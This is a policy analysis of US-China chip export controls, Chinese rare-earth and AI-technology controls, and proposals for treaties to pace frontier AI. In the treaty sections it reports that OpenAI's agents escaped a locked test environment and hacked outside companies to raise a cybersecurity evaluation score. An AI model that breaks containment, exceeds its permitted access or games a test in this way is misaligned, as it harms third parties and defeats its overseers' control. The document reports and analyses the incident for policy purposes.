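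China's limited demand for the H200 is awkward for those who favor selling. Days after Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Sacks said that China was turning the chips down because it wanted semiconductor independence. In November 2026, in an interview reported by AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Huang could answer that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. If that is true, though, selling now can't restore the old dependence.

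China might also buy American chips while building its own industry. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said a supply of controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The executive obviously wanted the chips, but if that assessment is right, sales would give China computing power now without making it much more dependent on American chips later.

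### Does a chip for China mean one fewer for America?

Making H200s for China can reduce the supply of newer chips for other buyers. TSMC makes the H200's processor with a process closely related to the one it uses for Nvidia's newer B200, and the two chips use the same kind of scarce memory. An H200 has six stacks of it and a B200 has eight, so the memory in four H200s would be enough for three B200s. Those three would have a combined TPP of 108,000, compared with 63,328 for the four H200s. If memory is the bottleneck, every four H200s sent to China could deprive other buyers of about 70 percent more computing power than China gains.

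The conflict should ease as American buyers move to Rubin, which uses a newer TSMC process and a newer generation of memory. Nvidia could then make H200s on production lines that its best customers no longer need. The conflict won't disappear, though, because memory companies can convert factories from one generation to the next.

BIS's condition about American orders protects only customers in the United States who will use the chips there. A German company could wait longer for its chips because Nvidia was supplying buyers in Shanghai, and the exporter would still meet the condition. That is a serious omission for Amodei, who wants democracies to share chips freely and deny them to adversaries.

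Scarcity also weakens the argument that chip sales to China fund American research. In the shortage of 2026, Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so a chip sold in China mostly replaces a sale elsewhere and brings in little extra money. The case for selling would be stronger once supply catches up, because sales to China would then add revenue without taking chips from other buyers.

### Can Washington use the dependence as leverage?

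If Chinese companies relied on Nvidia, Washington could influence them by threatening to cut them off, even if it never did so. But the threat works only if the companies believe it, which gives them a strong reason to find another supplier before Washington acts. Washington cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and relented in July. After that, it would have been unwise for a Chinese company to build a ten-year plan around American chips.

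Huang made this point himself, though for a different purpose. When CNN asked him in July 2025 whether the Chinese military would use Nvidia's chips, he said that it couldn't rely on them because America could limit the supply at any time. Chinese commercial companies can see the same risk.

A cut-off would also take effect slowly. Chips that Nvidia has already delivered keep working for years, so the buyer is hurt only when it needs more or better ones. The threat would be useful in a long dispute but nearly useless in a week-long crisis.

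Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on frontier AI, but Amodei doesn't want to trade them, and American negotiators have kept them out of the talks. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently second, so America must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. This is a problem for Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps in negotiations, because while a lead gives China a reason to want limits on America, it also gives America less reason to accept limits that would let China catch up.

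### What each side expects to happen

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If AI that transforms military power arrives by 2028, the number of chips China has in 2027 matters far more than Huawei's market share in 2035. Amodei believes something close to this, and in June he rejected treating AI as a trade matter in which the aim is to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". If progress takes decades, Huang's worry about creating a strong competitor matters more. Both could be right, since the controls might hold China back for five years and still leave a tougher rival afterwards.

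Several of their claims are specific enough to test:

| Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of advanced chips | Amodei | Smuggled and rented chips reach that scale despite serious enforcement |
| Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027 | Estimate cited by Anthropic | Huawei's share holds steady or rises |
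| Closing the gaps and stopping distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Anthropic | Washington does both and Chinese models stay a few months behind |
| Legal sales keep Chinese developers on American technology | Huang, Sacks, Lutnick | Licences are available and Chinese companies still move to Huawei |
| Bans speed up China's chip industry | Huang | Chinese output grows no faster than its supply of equipment and memory allows |

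Poor enforcement makes the claims about controls harder to judge. At the December hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). If Chinese models keep up, Amodei can blame poor enforcement, and Huang can reply that proper enforcement is impossible.

### Treasury and Commerce in November 2026

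By November, administration officials were fighting with each other over chips in public. The immediate cause was Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling scandal. Bessent wanted it on the Entity List, but Lutnick, whose department keeps the list, had not added it. Megaspeed said there was no evidence of illegal exports and that it took its legal obligations very seriously.

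Bessent challenged Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room on the Thursday after the midterm elections, according to unnamed sources in Curi and Caputo (2026), *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. Lutnick reportedly replied that he would look into it. The Commerce Department says the conversation never happened.

On 12 November Huang resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. He says he never gave her confidential information, and he returned to the job later that month. The morning after Huang resigned, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

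In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). This was an odd description of a policy that allows the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. A week later, Bessent named the H200 as the limit and credited Trump with a "very firm line".

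Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had resisted action on Megaspeed for fear of escalating the trade war. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a Washington Post report that Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions and that Lutnick objected for the same reason. This reported motive is diplomatic and has little to do with getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology, so it would apply even if Huawei did not exist. It may also explain why Commerce, as Curi and Caputo found, had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year.

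Trump wouldn't choose between them. On 16 November he told reporters that one of the two wanted to be friendly with China while the other wanted "a blowup", and that he understood both sides and would make a decision. The same day, Commerce announced the remote-access rule that Bessent's Treasury had helped write, so Bessent had won on rented chips. After the Shenzhen summit he played down the quarrel, saying everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

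The two men were arguing mainly about enforcement. Bessent wanted action against Megaspeed and limits on rentals but, unlike Amodei, he defended a policy that lets Nvidia sell China the H200. He also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so he has his own reasons to avoid a complete break, and he says America wants to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off. Most of those who want to end H200 sales are in Congress. The Senate Banking Committee has asked Lutnick to testify on 17 December and, as Mollman and Feldman report, has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

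## China's case, and the restrictions it imposes in return

American officials argue over how many chips to let China buy, but the Chinese government denies that they have any right to decide. It has also introduced its own export controls, some of them closely modelled on American law.

### Beijing's official position

Beijing sets out what it wants most fully in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. The plan describes AI as an "international public good" and calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also urges leading countries to help the Global South with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training, and names the UN as the main channel for governing AI. On safety, it supports risk testing, shared information about threats and ways for countries to recognise each other's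 safety assessments.

The plan calls for countries to build data centres faster, and it includes no cap on compute, no pause and no inspections. A July 2026 follow-up has the same emphasis. Its eight areas include better access to computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Xi emphasized AI's dangers more in his two autumn meetings with Trump. In Shenzhen he asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks, Guangming Online reported. He also calls for human control of AI, but neither he nor the plan explains what that would require of a developer.

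Chinese ministries describe the chip controls as containment under the pretext of national security. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that, the day after Washington announced its remote-access rule in November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

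China's charge of containment has some basis. The word is fair for John Moolenaar's proposal to hold China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's, which would restrict hospitals and online shops as well as the army. But the chips have both civilian and military uses, so a control aimed only at military users is hard to enforce.

The claim that developing countries have a right to the technology also serves China's interests, since China is the main target of the barriers it wants removed. The claim probably became more persuasive in November, when Washington began requiring licences for chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries. But Beijing weakens it by asking in the plan for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, since the United States could use the same word to defend its own controls.

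### Disagreements among Chinese experts

Many Chinese economists and officials care more about using AI than about having the best model. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage was its factories, its range of industries and its cost-conscious business owners. Asia Times quotes him as predicting that the real winners will be the companies that install AI in factories and retrain the workers. On this view, China can gain a great deal from models slightly behind the frontier.

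Some of China's leading computer scientists are more worried about the most advanced AI systems themselves. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, both now at Tsinghua University, met Western scientists in Beijing and signed a joint statement on "red lines". They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such warnings are respectable in Beijing, where the government's non-binding safety framework also discusses loss of control. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the scientists have when safety conflicts with growth.

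Scholars of international relations tend to favour limited cooperation. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* starts from the agreement in May 2026 to open an official dialogue.

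Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says comprehensive cooperation is unrealistic for now, but sees a shared interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent had described the aim of the talks in almost the same way. But even Chinese scholars who want the talks to succeed connect safety with chips. The paper calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which is a problem for the Americans, who have kept chips out of it.

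Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, was more pessimistic before the September summit, predicting "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on chips, according to Asia Times. That forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The incident channel is more useful than Chen predicted, but it has no published rules, and Washington tightened the chip controls two months later.

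### Rare earths and other minerals

China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Foreign carmakers soon ran short of rare-earth magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week in May. That July, Washington lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so rare earths may not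 have been the only reason. The episode is still the best evidence that China can use minerals to loosen American chip controls.

On 29 September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by companies on the list. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* points out that China announced its broadest rare earth controls ten days later. The new controls added five more elements and, for the first time, covered goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths.

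These rules resemble American ones in several ways. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes a Chinese 50 percent ownership test, a presumption of denial for military users and special provisions for some semiconductor and AI uses. The special provisions would have given Beijing case-by-case control over rare earths used to make advanced chips, including in Taiwan and South Korea. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, also gave a similar justification, citing the metals' military uses.

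After Trump and Xi met in Busan, Beijing suspended the October controls for a year and Washington suspended its ownership rule. On 9 November 2026, the day before the Chinese suspension was due to expire, Beijing extended it by only two months. The extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and China granted it while negotiating a wider trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

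China had used other minerals in the same way. In December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of antimony and of gallium and germanium, which are both used in semiconductors. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on these materials.

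| Chinese measure | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on goods made abroad (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Limits on exporting 23 AI technologies (October 2026) | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

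Because the extensions were short, both suspensions run out within weeks of Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami. If the Americans disappoint Beijing there, it can restore the controls by letting the suspensions lapse. Under the licensing requirements still in force, Chinese officials can also take longer over applications from American suppliers without announcing anything that Washington could retaliate against.

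As with Nvidia's chips, each threat to cut off the minerals weakens them as leverage, because buyers start looking for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep most of this leverage through the period that Amodei thinks will decide the AI race.

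### Refusing Nvidia's chips

Beijing also restricts purchases of American chips. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to track it or switch it off. Nvidia said there were none. Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, some officials were offended by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted".

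The effect showed in Nvidia's H20 sales, which fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. American licensing delays explain some of the fall. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the lack of large orders.

The H200 is a much more capable chip, but it has fared little better. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. That would allow up to 750,000 chips in total, more than three times the number of GPUs in xAI's Colossus data centre in mid-2025. Nvidia had not delivered any by 25 May. Bessent's remarks in November, which AsiaOne reported, suggest that orders were still scarce, though neither government has published a count.

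Trump said in May that the Chinese "chose not to" buy American chips because they wanted to develop their own. Scholars at Fudan University reply that this confuses cause and effect. The American testing gives Chinese officials a reason to worry about tampering, and the 25 percent payment means that China's data centres would help fund the US government. The scholars say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on a supply that Washington can cut off.

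China is probably turning Nvidia away both to help its own chipmakers and because it worries about security. Chinese chips already made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan's figures, and rejecting Nvidia guarantees Huawei and its domestic rivals more customers. The security worry also has some basis, since members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

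The refusals give China little leverage over Washington. They cost Nvidia money, but the senators who want to end H200 sales are happy to see the orders fail. The refusals do make the H200 less useful to American negotiators, who can't get much in return for a chip that Beijing doesn't want. But they also deprive Chinese developers of computing power they could have used now. China's angry response to the remote-access rule suggests that it still values access to Nvidia's newer chips, at least when Chinese companies can rent them abroad.

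### The 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. It covers transfers of the technology itself, such as designs, know-how and models, so foreign customers could still buy ordinary products made with it.

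China's AI export bans cover tools that generate and mutate malicious code, the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The list of restricted technologies is broader. It includes designs for stacked AI chips and flash memory, along with voiceprint recognition, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

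For large models, the draft would restrict core technology that meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold matches the one in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so China may adopt this kind of rule just as the United States has dropped its own.

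One of the separate thresholds for agents covers those that can break a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 percent success on the steps. That threshold is low for the agents of late 2026, and whether most AI technology remains freely exportable, as the ministry promises, will depend on how officials apply it.

#### What the draft leaves out

Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the model itself stays where it is, but installing one on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight.

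The rule exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the exemption covers their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it is closed, so the exemption does not apply to it.

央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, says future open-source releases would instead receive automatic licences. So would data centres that Chinese companies run for themselves abroad, and having chips manufactured abroad. Members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help. Automatic licences are quick, but exporters would still need them, and Beijing could later make them slower or harder to get.

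Fast approval for open releases also conflicts with the ministry's stated reason for the controls. The ministry warns that dangerous AI could reach "non-state actors", but it promises near-instant approval for releases that anyone, including criminals, can download. Unless officials plan to hold back the most dangerous models, the draft would do more to keep technology from foreign companies than from hackers.

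#### The registration duty

The list is a draft and was open for public comment until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect at once. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreigner. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. Companies must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at roughly what price. This gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what until the final list takes effect, when the requirement ends.

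The rule on foreign control reflects the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Under the new list, officials could object to a similar move before the technology left China.

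MOFCOM says the list does not target any country. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, was franker. He told Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the list keeps China's best work from being "cherry-picked". The list also gives Beijing something new to bargain with. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Many American start-ups build on Chinese open models. If the next Kimi model were available only in China, they would have to use an older version or pay an American developer.

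This is much weaker leverage than rare earths, because American companies can use other models but cannot quickly replace Chinese magnets. Beijing would also lose influence abroad by using it. Former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

### Who is trying to slow whom?

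Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Critics of Beijing in Washington go further, arguing that a country that is behind gains from anything that slows the leader, and that China talks about safety while it catches up by distilling American models. A White House memorandum this spring described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, mainly from China.

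MOFCOM answered the distillation charge in July by saying that Chinese models had been released very close in time to the American ones they had supposedly copied, that some were ahead in certain abilities, and that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. It called the threat of sanctions "AI hegemonism". The timing argument is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can copy a model before gaining access to it, but a developer could still have learned a lot from the previous version.

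On guardrails, China replies that Washington is the one using safety to preserve the current order of AI powers. Fudan's scholars question how large the American lead is, citing a gap of 2.7 percent in March on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Chen accuses the United States of seeking global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development while still denying China chips fitted that suspicion, and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script.

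Beijing's formal proposals give little support to the American suspicion that China wants to use diplomacy to slow OpenAI and Anthropic. A government with that aim would ask for limits on training, and the Action Plan has none. The incident channel would not slow anyone either. There would be more reason for suspicion if China proposed a pause while keeping its own programmes closed to inspection.

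The dispute is already affecting the talks. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. China demanded that the restrictions end and urged the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

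## The case for a binding agreement to limit frontier AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing has asked the other to limit how capable its AI becomes. Proposals for such a limit come from researchers, think tanks and, since July 2026, the AI companies and their own employees. The argument for a binding agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that humans could not control would endanger everyone, whichever country built it.
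2. No developer or country can safely stop alone, because its competitors would carry on.
3. The most capable AI needs scarce inputs, mainly chips, that governments can find and control.
4. The leading powers should therefore agree on limits that bind all of them.

### Why the first premise matters most

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the first premise in a September essay quoted by Fortune (2026). He called modern AI "grown more than designed" and warned that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". No one writes a model's goals into it or can reliably identify them after training.

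In July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident shows that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of a model. Experts disagree about whether developers would permanently lose control of far more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

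The second premise has wide support, even among opponents of a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent argued against a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Advocates of a treaty see the same problem as a reason to negotiate.

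The third premise depends on the chip supply chain. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but advanced chips come from a handful of companies and fill large buildings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

The case depends mostly on its first premise, which concerns whether anyone could control superintelligence. If whoever built it could control it, Dario Amodei's argument for an American lead would be hard to answer, because a limit would give up a decisive advantage. But a lead would only determine which country caused the disaster if nobody could control it. People who think control is possible with enough time can want both a lead and a limit, as Amodei does. The danger also has to be loss of control specifically, because fear of terrorists misusing AI justifies rules on who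 can get a model, but not a ceiling on what the American and Chinese governments may build for themselves.

### A fixed ceiling

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes the most detailed draft treaty so far. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded that limit, at about 4 × 10^24. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

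A second limit applies to chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The number follows from the training limits. At 8 bits an H100 does about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed do

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16

operations per second. They would reach 10^22 in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. For comparison, a Chinese company can rent about 47 times as much computing power abroad without anyone needing a US licence under November's remote-access rule.

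The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council that could later admit others. Each would have a veto, including over the technical body that manages the details. A government that discovered a forbidden training run would have to report it, and halt it if the run was under its control. If a government persisted, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

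Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other states would therefore get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could face sanctions for staying out. Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state, could accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

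The halt could last decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the control problem. The paper concedes that the political will for such a halt does not exist and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

Earlier proposals set very different limits on training compute. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil's threshold was 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25, 10,000 times as high. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits mostly reflect how cautious each proposer is.

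### Limits that depend on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow large training runs but require developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Governments would find this easier to sign, since they would give up little unless auditors found a danger. But it relies heavily on the audits, and the British government's AI institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon.

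The treaty's strictness would therefore depend on whether the institutes had to prove that a model was dangerous or the developer had to prove that it was safe. If the institutes had to prove danger, a pause might come too late. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. No developer can do that with confidence for a very capable model, so their rule could turn a conditional treaty into something close to a ban. American and Chinese auditors might also disagree, especially if one side stood to gain from pausing the other's best model.

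A milder plan would test models only before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that a neutral body set standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models against them. Websites that host open-weight models would have to check for certification, so the rules would apply to Chinese models too. But OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a check at release would have come too late to stop them.

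### The pacing proposals of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among those who signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They were concerned that AI that does the research for its own successors could speed up progress until people no longer understood the results.

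The employees did not ask for a slowdown now or say how one would work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz defends starting with the tools for a slowdown. He argues that companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse means.

The Center for American Progress published its plan shortly before the US-China talks in September. It proposed five results:

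- a direct line for urgent AI safety warnings;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The two governments have since agreed on a version of the first and on a regular dialogue. They have not published a definition of the threat, without which neither would know when it was supposed to slow down. The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a Chinese state television post that set conditions for the talks, so Beijing might find it hard to refuse to discuss what it means. The think tank also argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule.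 The party probably worries more about a reckless American company than about a Chinese one.

OpenAI's position also changed during the year. Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

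Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current text. Still, OpenAI says it paused training of its best models in September and that this hurt its competitive position, so it has a commercial reason to want rules that also bind its rivals.

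| Proposal | What it would limit | Threshold | Who checks | After a breach or warning sign | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chip clusters and some research | 10^24 operations; 16 H100s outside monitored sites | American and Chinese inspectors; a joint technical body | Halt, then sanctions, then disruption | Chips for members only |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development that auditors find too risky | Audits above a set amount of compute | A network of AI safety institutes | Institutes can order a pause | Take part through the network |
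| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The pace of automated AI development | Left open | Left open | Left open | An international effort with US support |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing yet | A "genuine security threat", to be defined | For later talks | For later talks | Washington would consult allies |
| OpenAI | AI's ability relative to people | No first limit set | Not stated | Not stated | Addressed to AI companies |

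### Can a limit keep up with better methods?

A compute cap limits how much compute goes into a model, but better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, which the treaty would permit. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

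One answer is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti and Wasil wanted it reviewed at least once a year. But the permitted clusters would have to shrink as well, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict the research that produces better algorithms. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which they consider few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

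The research ban in the 2025 draft treaty has become harder to enforce since it was written. Its drafters warned that if an existing model could do much of the work of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI's agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled researchers several days. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive rules than the draft contains.

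A cap could instead apply to the quality of the trained model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a text and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

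loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the perplexity that a given amount of compute achieves, so a company could not use such a method to get around a limit on perplexity. For this reason, a commentator from the AI testing group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

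Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on pretraining loss. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904 (a perplexity of about 2.5), but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. That fear is understandable after the July escape, in which OpenAI's agents were pursuing a higher test score.

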